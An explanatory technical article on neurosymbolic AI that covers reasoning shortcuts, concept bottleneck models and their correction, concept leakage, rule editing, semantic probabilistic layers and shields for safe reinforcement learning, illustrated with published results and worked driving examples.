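rsbench includes tasks in which separate processing is not enough. In even-odd addition, the training pairs consist of two even digits or two odd digits, never one of each. Only 16 of the 100 possible pairs appear, so the network can give the digits other meanings without getting any of these sums wrong. Another task uses computer-generated traffic scenes, in which the system has to decide whether the car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

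Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of system ten times each. They scored outputs and concepts with F1, which combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. For the driving task, they also tested the systems under rules changed to let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency.

| System | Even-odd sums | Even-odd digits | Driving decisions | Driving concepts | Decisions under changed rules |
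|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Plain network using CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog got most of the sums right while misclassifying nearly every digit, and it used only about half of the ten digits. On a third task, judging whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern, it reached 0.87 on outputs and 0.25 on concepts. The concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then applies a learned formula instead of given rules. It had an advantage on concepts because it received labels for some of them, including labels for about 700 traffic scenes.

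The plain networks had no concept outputs to score, so Bortolotti and colleagues used TCAV, a post-hoc method that searches a trained network's internal numbers for directions that correspond to human concepts. They warn that TCAV adds noise of its own, so the networks may have represented the concepts better than the scores suggest. Even with that noise, the concepts found in a plain network scored 0.44 on the driving task, nearly as high as the 0.49 for the concepts that DeepProbLog reported.

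The results under changed rules are mixed too. The plain network, which has no rule layer to update, lost about half its score. But the network built on CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images, lost the least and finished with a much higher score than DeepProbLog. In this test, good general-purpose image features helped more than explicit rules applied to badly learned concepts.

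Results on real street images were similar. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the BDD-OIA dashcam collection, with 21 concepts and rules that the system could not break. It scored 0.71 on decisions but only 0.39 on concepts. For some decisions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever was on the road.

The problem persists with newer methods. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) tested a 2023 technique that uses the network's predictions to guide a search among the concept combinations the rules allow. One task was to tell valid from invalid 4 × 4 Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits. The system correctly classified 76% of the boards but only 32% of the digits, when guessing would give about 25%. Sudoku rules only require the digits in each row, column and block to differ, so all 24 consistent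 ways of naming the four digits work equally well.

They also trained the technique on even-odd addition and tested it on pairs with one even and one odd digit. It read 27% of the digits correctly and got 5% of the sums right. The shortcut that fit the training pairs failed on most of the new combinations.

### Remedies and their limits

Each of the main remedies removes some wrong readings. The example with two sums shows how much they differ:

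| Addition to the training | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| A label for whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| A label for the product of the digits | 4 |
| Two more pairs, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| The correct digit for one image of a 4 and one of a 2 | 1 |

Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable remedy, but it gives up a main attraction of the approach, learning concepts from output labels alone. In theory, a network that processes the whole scene at once could also get every labelled combination of concepts right and still get the rest wrong. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are up to 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations to label. On BDD-OIA, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.39 to 0.61, while its decision score fell from 0.71 to 0.68. Some of the labels were poor;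 for many images in which the car could turn left, annotators had marked the concepts that would permit the turn as absent.

In multi-task training, the system learns several tasks with the same concepts, so a reading has to work for all of them. In one experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a few digit pairs. Its concept score was 0.00 when it learned only their sums, 0.38 when it learned only their products, and nearly 1.00 when it learned both. It is hard to find a second task that separates the right concepts, and to get labels for it. In their later overview, Marconato and colleagues state that sums and products together leave only the correct reading in the example with two pairs. This is a mistake, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. A model that swaps 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, still gets every answer right, which is why the table gives four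 readings.

Developers can sometimes change the rules instead. A rule that red and green lights never appear together would help separate red lights from pedestrians, if the training images include pedestrians at green lights. But nobody can add such a rule to arithmetic without changing what addition means.

Reconstruction needs no extra labels. A second network has to redraw the input from the predicted concepts (along with separate information about style, such as handwriting), which is hard if a 3 and a 5 have both become a 4. This prevents concepts from merging but not from being swapped, so the reading in the original example, with 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, passes easily. Redrawing a whole street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

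Combining remedies can work even when each one fails alone. On even-odd addition, Marconato and colleagues tried reconstruction, labels for some of the concepts, and an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often. Each alone left DeepProbLog's concept score below 0.01. Labels and the entropy term together raised it to 0.88, and all three raised it to 0.96. With all three, Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.99 but semantic loss only 0.47, so a combination that works for one design may not work for another.

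Prototypes, which Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia adapted to this problem in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), need fewer labels than full concept labelling. The network turns each image into a vector. For each concept, the system averages the vectors of a few labelled examples, then assigns new images to the concept with the closest average. According to Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that this reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labelling does, if images of the same concept form well-separated clusters. Such clusters are plausible for digits but less so for concepts such as "the road is clear", which can look very different from one image to the next.

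Galván-López and colleagues tested prototypes with a single labelled image per concept, plus altered copies of it. On even-odd addition, the 2025 method classified 85% of the digits correctly on average, but results varied widely between runs because some still ended in shortcuts. Their method, Soft-PNet, stores concept combinations that satisfy the rules, scores them by how well they match the labelled examples, and trains the network towards the highest-scoring ones. It classified 96% of the digits correctly and got 93% of the sums right, compared with 27% and 5% for the technique without prototypes. On Sudoku, both prototype methods classified about 99% of the digits correctly.

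These gains are impressive for ten labelled images, but the tasks consist of clean digits and simple shapes. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work. In the overview by Marconato and colleagues, four of ten remedies, including concept labels and prototypes, have results on BDD-OIA, and none of the four eliminated shortcuts there.

When a system learns its rules as well as its concepts, both can be wrong and still produce the right outputs together. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut and note that such shortcuts can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind. Concept labels help less with these systems, since a system can identify every concept correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

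Correct concepts may also not be enough for a system to handle new problems. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, compared models on visual logic puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, rules or chains of reasoning. A model trained only for what they call grounding failed to generalize, while one trained on both grounding and step-by-step reasoning succeeded. But their "grounding" model learned to produce the finished solution from the image in a single step. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of training on intermediate steps than for what correctly learned symbols can do alone.

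### Signalling doubt, and the dispute over independence

If developers cannot remove a shortcut, the system could at least indicate which concepts are doubtful. A car that cannot tell pedestrians from red lights should have low confidence in both concepts and high confidence in green lights. Marconato and colleagues report that, in practice, neurosymbolic systems tend to have very high confidence even in concepts they have learned wrongly.

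One reason may be that many of these systems treat concepts as independent given the image. Suppose the input is two handwritten bits, 1 and 0, and the output is true if the bits differ. A network that reads every 1 as 0 and every 0 as 1 gets all the outputs right, so the output labels cannot distinguish "1, 0" from "0, 1". A system that reflected this ambiguity would give each reading a probability of 0.5, but a system with independent concepts cannot do this. If it gives each bit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1, it spreads the probability evenly over all four combinations, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", for which the output is false. The probability of the correct output then drops from 1 to 0.5. This raises the training loss sharply, so training favors a network that chooses one of the two readings with full confidence.

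Emile van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under most ways of applying rules, systems that assume independence cannot detect their own shortcuts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues, including van Krieken, describes two methods that avoid this problem.

The first, called bears, trains several concept extractors and rewards them for disagreeing while they all fit the labels. One may classify pedestrians as red lights and another may do the reverse. Averaging their predictions makes the system uncertain about those two concepts but not about green lights, because all the extractors agree on those. Five to ten extractors are usually enough, though each one adds to the computation needed for training.

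The second, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps. Each step treats the remaining concepts as independent but can use what earlier steps revealed, so the final prediction can include dependencies between concepts. In experiments, NeSyDM matched or outperformed bears at calibration and at recognizing concepts in unfamiliar data.

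Neither method repairs the concepts. An ambulance whose model is uncertain whether an object is a pedestrian or a red light still needs a rule for that case. But developers can use the uncertainty to decide which labels to collect. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people about the most uncertain concepts fixes shortcuts with fewer labels than standard ways of choosing examples.

Marra and colleagues, writing after a 2026 workshop of the French research agency CNRS, say that one misconception about the field is that symbolic concepts must be independent. They point to alternatives such as Markov logic, which attaches weights to logical rules.

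This reply is consistent with the 2025 proof, which only concerns systems that make the assumption, but it shows that the proof's conclusion does not extend to neurosymbolic AI as a whole. The assumption is common because it greatly reduces the computation needed to sum over concept combinations. Even NeSyDM relies on it within each step for that reason.

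## Correcting a model by changing its concepts or rules

To correct a mistake in a system's trace, a person can override the wrong concept for that image only, retrain the network to stop making the mistake, or change the rule that derives the output from the concepts. Most experiments have tested overriding concepts, usually in concept bottleneck models.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has the same two parts as the driving system, but both learn from data. The network learns its concepts from labels, and the second part, usually much simpler, learns a formula that predicts the output from those concepts alone.

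*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The other was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 grades, slightly better than the 0.44 of an end-to-end network. On the birds, bottleneck models did worse, misidentifying the species 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an end-to-end network.

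Developers can train the two parts separately, so that the second part learns from the true concepts, or in sequence, so that it learns from the network's predicted concepts. They can also train both parts jointly, which lets the network adjust its concepts to improve the output. The choice affects how well later corrections work.

### An intervention step by step

Suppose the second part of a car's model has learned this formula:

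score = 6 × red light + 6 × pedestrian − green light − 3

The probability of "stop" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). An intervention then goes as follows:

1. The network predicts 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The score is 3.5 and the probability of "stop" is 0.97.
2. A person sees that the "red light" is a shop sign and sets that concept to 0.
3. The second part recalculates. The score is now −1.9 and the probability of "stop" is 0.13, so the car goes.

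The correction leaves the network's weights as they were, so the network may misread the next shop sign too.

Some models pass on raw concept scores instead of probabilities, and a raw score has no natural value for "true". Koh and colleagues set a concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores for "true" and to the 5th for "false". When they switched a jointly trained bird model to probabilities, corrections worked better, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

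### How much corrections help

Koh and colleagues simulated a perfect expert by replacing predicted concepts with their labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The separately trained model did best when all ten were corrected, because its second part had learned from true concepts. A joint model that gave concept accuracy very little weight in training got slightly worse when corrected.

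Which concepts the expert checks first also matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that halving the error on the bird task took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. This strategy finds low-confidence mistakes first, so in the car example the expert would check the pedestrian (0.2) before the shop sign (0.9). On a collection of skin-disease images, it worked best to start with the concepts whose correction was expected to change the output most, leaving aside a method that needs the true concepts in advance.

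The bird results are also flattering because researchers usually give every bird of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, since the original labels were noisy. A fully corrected list of concepts then almost identifies the species, and the error falls to zero. On the skin images, about 29% of the answers were still wrong after every concept had been corrected. Corrections on these images increased the error of models whose second part had learned from predicted concepts.

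Majority voting can also cause an accurate correction to produce the wrong classification. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model could identify the birds with white underparts correctly if it predicted black, but that correcting the colour to white could lead it to the wrong species.

Another common practice is to set a concept to "false" when the relevant part of the bird is out of sight. This can make a correct concept wrong, because a black wing is still black when it is hidden. When Shin and colleagues did this to images for which the model already had every concept right, the error rose more than sevenfold.

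Real users are less reliable than simulated experts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people in total. In the first, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and some saw AI predictions that were 80% accurate. Participants got 76% right without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences between the three groups with help were not statistically significant. The second study used photographs of sparrows. Across both studies, people did better with concept bottleneck models than alone or with plain AI advice only when they found the task hard, could easily identify the concepts and actively used the controls.

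### When a true correction makes the output worse

Suppose the training images include roads blocked by fallen trees, labelled "stop", but there is no concept for trees. The network can still get these images right by hiding the information in its red-light score. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the second part use only that concept, with the formula 10 × red light − 3:

| Scene | Red-light score | Probability of "stop" |
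|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Fallen tree | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Red light | 0.95 | over 0.99 |

If any score below 0.5 counts as "no red light", the network predicts the concept correctly every time. A person who sees a score of 0.40 on a road without a traffic light would be justified in setting it to 0. That change lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.05, and the car drives into the tree.

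Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. If a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, its scores for those concepts may also carry hidden signs that the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's information about the spread.

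Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both got essentially all concepts and outputs right on images of simple 3D shapes. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy. The other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below what a second part trained on true concepts can reach.

They measure leakage with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For concept i, the leakage about the output is

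CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

- ĉ_i is the predicted score, c_i the true concept and y the output label.
- I is mutual information.
- H(y) is the total uncertainty about the output, which scales the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose half of the road scenes are clear, a quarter have a tree and a quarter have a red light. "Stop" and "go" are equally common, so H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether there really is a red light provides 0.31 bits about the decision, but the network's score determines the decision and so provides the full 1 bit. The leakage is 0.69. A second measure applies the same calculation to the information that one concept's score carries about another concept. In eight test settings, the correlation between the first measure and the accuracy lost under full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

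### Removing leakage or living with it

The simplest way to remove leakage is to train the two parts separately and round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. Giving the concept labels more weight in joint training also reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that some always remained.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to reveal its concept but doesn't stop it from revealing anything else. They add a penalty that pulls a concept's internal score towards one fixed value when the concept is true and another when it is false. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related penalty and reports that, in simulated corrections, accuracy rose steadily with each additional group of concepts corrected.

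In the driving example, these methods would give the fallen tree and the clear road the same red-light score. Corrections would become safe, but the car would no longer stop for trees until someone added a concept for them.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a useful model needs some leakage. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified species with 47.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a model that also used 500 unlabelled numbers. The second model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalized wrong outputs when all concepts were set to their true values. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were also in the top five for the model without leakage. When trained without the penalty, the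 average was 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage and corrections can coexist. But a user of the more accurate model sees 22 concepts and not what the other 500 numbers mean, so the explanation is partial. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and replies that a model without leakage cannot fully explain the task with an incomplete list of concepts either. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the output but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

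However, the penalty only covers cases in which someone corrects every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). They trained bird models with 50 concepts each and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 improved the average result, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before the first correction.

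Correcting only some of a model's concepts can create a combination that the part making the final prediction has never encountered. If a network mistakes a red light for a green one and a person corrects only the red-light concept, that part receives concept values in which both lights are on.

Verghese and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever one more true correction increases the loss:

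max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, while accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. Any increase in loss counts as harm, so the share of harmful orders does not measure severity. On average, the largest increase in loss along each order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Harm was more common when the chosen concepts left more of the task unexplained, which suggests that adding missing concepts would help too.

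### Concepts from pretrained models

Label-free concept bottleneck models don't require people to label concepts by hand. A language model typically proposes the concepts, and a model trained on images and text scores how well each image matches them. Marra and colleagues warn that these systems may inherit mismatches between names and meanings from the pretrained models. For instance, if photographs captioned "hooked beak" mostly show hawks, the score may respond to hawks in general, even when the beak is hidden. Setting "hooked beak" to false would then also remove evidence about feathers and posture.

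Such mismatches are hard to detect because there are no concept labels to compare with. The leakage measures of Parisini and colleagues also need true labels, so developers would have to label at least a test set. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than end-to-end networks. Label-free models also depend on concepts that people can put into words and on pretrained models that cover the field, which rules out some specialized tasks.

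### Teaching a model from a corrected explanation

To make a correction last, developers can retrain the model on feedback about its explanations. This is most useful when the training data contain a misleading pattern. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the colours change in the test images. An end-to-end network classified 100% of the training images correctly and 23% of the test images. A heat map showed that the network was using the correct region, the digit itself, but could not show that it was using the colour. For the same reason, users cannot train the network to ignore colour by marking the right pixels.

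Their main experiment used computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training images the cube is always grey. The neurosymbolic model first lists each object's shape, size, colour and material. A second network classifies the scene from this list, and an attribution method estimates how much each entry contributed. If the estimate for "grey" is high, the user marks it as irrelevant. Retraining then adds a penalty for the difference between the model's explanation and the user's.

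Stammer and colleagues simulated the users. The end-to-end network received the outlines of the relevant objects as feedback, and the neurosymbolic model received the true class rules. The table gives the percentage of test scenes classified correctly:

| Scenes and model | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Three classes, end-to-end | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| Three classes, neurosymbolic | 81.7 | 91.3 |
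| Seven classes, end-to-end | 84.5 | 89.3 |
| Seven classes, neurosymbolic | 91.0 | 95.0 |

With three classes, feedback on named attributes was far more effective than the other kind, but with seven classes the two helped about equally. The neurosymbolic model also started with an advantage because its object recognizer had learned from labelled attributes.

A single general instruction, "never use grey", had mixed results. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53% to 84%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The average for the other two classes must therefore have fallen from about 96% to about 83%.

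These explanations are also less direct than the car's trace. The part that classifies the scene is a neural network, so the explanation is a post-hoc estimate of what that network used. The penalty discourages the use of grey but does not prevent it.

### Editing a rule

When a model's rules are explicit, a developer can change them without retraining. The new rule applies to every later input, and its consequences follow exactly from the concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, the nearest equivalent is to adjust a learned weight, which is harder to connect to a specific requirement.

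Rule edits can still go wrong if the new rule conflicts with an old one. Suppose an ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. If the original rule is (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇔ stop, and a developer adds (emergency ∧ ¬pedestrian) ⇒ go without changing it, then in an emergency with a red light and no pedestrian, the new rule gives "go" and the original gives "stop". No decision satisfies both, so a system based on probabilistic logic discards that case and rescales the probabilities of the others.

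With the usual probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, the effect during an emergency is large:

| Case | Probability | Both rules together | Original rule rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 0.72 | contradiction | go |
| Both | 0.18 | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian only | 0.02 | stop | stop |
| Neither | 0.08 | go | go |
| **Probability of "go"** | | **0.29** | **0.80** |

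With both rules, only 0.28 of the probability remains. "Go" has 0.08 of that, so its final probability is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, and the ambulance stops at the light. The last column uses a single rewritten rule, (pedestrian ∨ (red ∧ ¬emergency)) ⇔ stop. Marconato and colleagues avoid the conflict by letting an alarm signal switch between two sets of rules. Because the rules are in logical form, a solver can search for such contradictions before the system runs.

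Even a consistent edit only works if the concepts are right, so a reasoning shortcut can defeat it.

### Steering and fine-tuning an end-to-end network

End-to-end networks can also be corrected, by steering or fine-tuning. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature by changing the network's internal numbers while it runs. Fine-tuning continues the network's training on new examples. Neither method needs a concept layer, but it is harder to know what else the correction changes.

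To steer a model, developers first have to find the right feature. When Koh and colleagues trained probes to read bird concepts from an end-to-end network, the probes were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. They also point out that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change that concept alone. For language models, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that steering such features can change behaviour in targeted ways, and that this, like correcting concepts, depends on knowing where the information about a concept is.

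Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and Marra and colleagues point out that training on human preferences does not ensure that the model's internal symbols mean what people intend. A car could learn from new examples to drive past a shop sign it had mistaken for a red light, but developers would need further tests to find out whether it now also ignores some real red lights.

| Correction | How long it lasts | When it has the intended effect |
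|---|---|---|
| Override a concept | One input | The person is right, the output depends on the concept, and its score carries nothing else that the output needs |
| Retrain on corrected explanations | Until the next training | The feedback names the real cause of the error and does not disturb other classes |
| Edit a rule | Until the next edit | The concepts are right and the rules do not conflict |
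| Steer a feature | While someone applies it | The feature matches one concept and affects the output |
| Fine-tune on examples | Until the next training | The examples cover the cases that matter |

The difference between the two kinds of network comes partly from training. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 internal numbers of an otherwise ordinary bird classifier, replaced them with true concept values during training, and penalized wrong outputs. The training didn't directly require these numbers to predict the concepts, but they came to track them fairly well, and correcting them improved the classifier's accuracy. The method still needs concept labels, but the result suggests that developers can make a network correctable without forcing every decision through a list of named concepts.

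## Enforcing rules on outputs and actions

Corrections depend on a person noticing a mistake, but some rules have to hold even when nobody is checking the system. A soft constraint only penalizes violations during training, while a hard constraint prevents them in the finished system.

### Why a low penalty guarantees nothing

A training penalty is an average, so it can hide rare failures. Suppose a network gives the legal decision a probability of 0.999 on 999 dashcam images and 0.01 on one more. The semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averages less than 0.006 over the 1,000 images, even though the car is almost certain to break the rule on the last one.

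The penalty is also computed only on the training images. A network trained on daytime scenes can have a near-zero penalty and still drive through red lights at night, because the trained network does not check its decisions against the rule.

Finally, training balances the penalty against the rest of the loss. If some images labelled "go" show drivers running a red light, the network may fit those labels even though doing so slightly raises the penalty. Marra and colleagues point out that rewards and penalties permit such trade-offs. As an alternative, they describe an explicit layer that checks, restricts, repairs or rejects the network's outputs.

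### Giving forbidden outputs zero probability

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed a layer of this kind to replace the last layer of a network. It suits tasks with many linked outputs, such as labelling an image when every cat must also count as an animal. The layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

- y is a complete set of labels for the input x.
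- q(y | x) is the probability that the network would give to this set without any rules.
- c(x, y) is the same kind of switch as in the reasoning layer's formula (1 if the set obeys the rules, otherwise 0), and Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "animal" 0.4, and treats the two as independent:

| Labels | Network alone | With the layer |
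|---|---|---|
| cat and animal | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| cat but not animal | 0.42 | 0 |
| animal but not cat | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| neither | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The network gives the highest probability to "cat and not animal". The layer sets that probability to zero and divides the others by their total, 0.58, so the most probable answer becomes "cat and animal".

The layer is also active during training, so the network learns how to divide probability among the permitted answers. It can also learn that some labels tend to occur together, which a network with independent outputs cannot represent.

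Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with penalty methods on three tasks. The first was the 4 × 4 grid task that Xu and colleagues had used to test semantic loss, and the second was to predict how people rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. The third was to find the cheapest route across 12 × 12 maps from the video game Warcraft II. The figures are percentages of test cases. "Correct" means that the whole output matched the right answer:

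| Method | Grid: valid | Grid: correct | Sushi: valid | Sushi: correct | Warcraft: valid | Warcraft: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.0 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| Semantic loss | 75.2 | 28.5 | 69.8 | 15.0 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Semantic loss with an entropy term | 91.6 | 30.1 | 96.0 | 18.2 | – | – |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100 | 37.6 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 78.2 |

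The layer scored highest on both validity and correctness in every task, but its valid answers were often wrong. On the sushi task, every output was a valid ranking, but almost four in five did not match the person's actual ranking. On Warcraft, the layer raised validity by 43 percentage points over the plain network and correctness by 23. Ahmed and colleagues report that the incorrect routes cost only slightly more than the best ones.

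The layer got 96.3% of individual map squares right, slightly fewer than the plain network's 97.7%. But a route with one square missing scores almost 100% on that measure, even though it doesn't connect the start to the destination.

Some of the improvement comes from modelling how labels go together, not from the guarantee. Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with an earlier method that also never breaks the label hierarchy, using twelve datasets with hierarchical labels. On eleven of them, the new layer gave significantly more answers that were fully correct. On the dataset of microscopic algae, 59% of its answers were fully correct, compared with 48% for the earlier method.

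### Shields for learning agents

Checking each output separately is not enough for an agent that acts in the world, because an action that looks harmless now can make an accident unavoidable later. This matters particularly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent trains or runs.

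Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from two things:

- The specification states what must never happen. They write it in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic.
- The abstraction is a simplified model of the environment. It describes everything that could happen after each action, without saying how likely it is.

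One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The specification includes G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), and requires the valve to keep each new setting for three seconds. In the abstraction, between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.

Software then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the abstraction allows. The software finds every state from which the controller can avoid failure forever. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

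For the tank, this means the valve must not open above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 100. Similarly, the valve must not close below 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow could empty the tank. Both limits follow from the specification and the abstraction, although neither number was written into the specification.

The shield can check actions before or after the agent chooses one. If it checks before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If it checks after, it replaces the chosen action if that action is unsafe. This second method also works for agents that have finished training, but the shield has to stay in place because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself.

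Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the video game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations and left the score unchanged. The shields for the tank, grid worlds and car each took about two seconds or less to compute.

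These tests made the shields' task easier by giving them accurate information about the environment. The Seaquest agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. In the grid worlds, the abstraction described the environment exactly.

### Shields that use probabilities

A classical shield needs to know for certain whether there is an obstacle ahead. When a network supplies that information, it comes as a probability. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, therefore multiply the agent's preference for each action by the probability that the action is safe:

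π′(a) = π(a) · P(safe | a) / Σ_b π(b) · P(safe | b)

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose action a on its own, and π′(a) is the probability after shielding. The sum runs over all available actions b. A short logic program computes P(safe | a) from the sensor readings.

Suppose the car's agent prefers "go" at 0.8 to "stop" at 0.2. The road is empty, but the network reports a red light with a probability of 0.9, so going is safe with a probability of 0.1:

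| Action | Agent's preference | Probability of being safe | Product | After shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| stop | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The shield lowers the chance of an unsafe action from 0.72 to 0.26. Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of shielding never makes the agent less safe, as measured by these probabilities. But it doesn't rule out unsafe actions, and a car that runs a red light a quarter of the time is still unsafe. The researchers therefore also penalize unsafe preferences during training, which combines the shield with a soft constraint.

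A classical shield would block "go" completely in this case, but it handles less certain readings poorly. If the network assigns a probability of 0.4 to a red light, a shield that rounds this to "no red light" leaves the probability of "go" at 0.8, while the probabilistic shield lowers it to 0.71.

Yang and colleagues trained agents on two configurations each of three games: collecting stars among fixed fires, collecting them among moving ghosts, and driving around a racetrack without touching the grass. This is how their method compared with the alternatives:

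| Compared with | Sensors | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | perfect | 50.2% fewer | 0.5% higher |
| Classical shield | perfect | 25.7% fewer | 4.8% higher |
| No shield | noisy | 51.3% fewer | 4.5% higher |
| Classical shield | noisy | 24.5% fewer | 6.5% higher |

About half the violations remained. On the racetrack, the classical shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even though its sensors were perfect. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's speed, so the shield allowed actions that came too late to keep a fast car on the track.

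In the game with ghosts, a shield that looked three steps ahead instead of one reduced the normalized violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the reward from 0.81 to 0.86. However, the logic program grows quickly with each step and needs to describe how the environment changes.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this by judging whole behaviours, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". A behaviour is safe if every step in it is safe, so three steps that are each safe with a probability of 0.9 give 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Since the steps depend on how the environment reacts, the method learns the average from experience:

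safety from here = safety of this step × (1 if the behaviour ends now, otherwise safety from the next position)

The researchers tested the shield in LogiCity, a simulated town where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On a large map with a long safe detour, the shielded agent committed 87% fewer violations than an agent with the same behaviours but no shield, and 83% fewer than an agent trained with a penalty adjusted to enforce the limit. When they trained the safety estimates beforehand in a separate phase, violations were close to zero.

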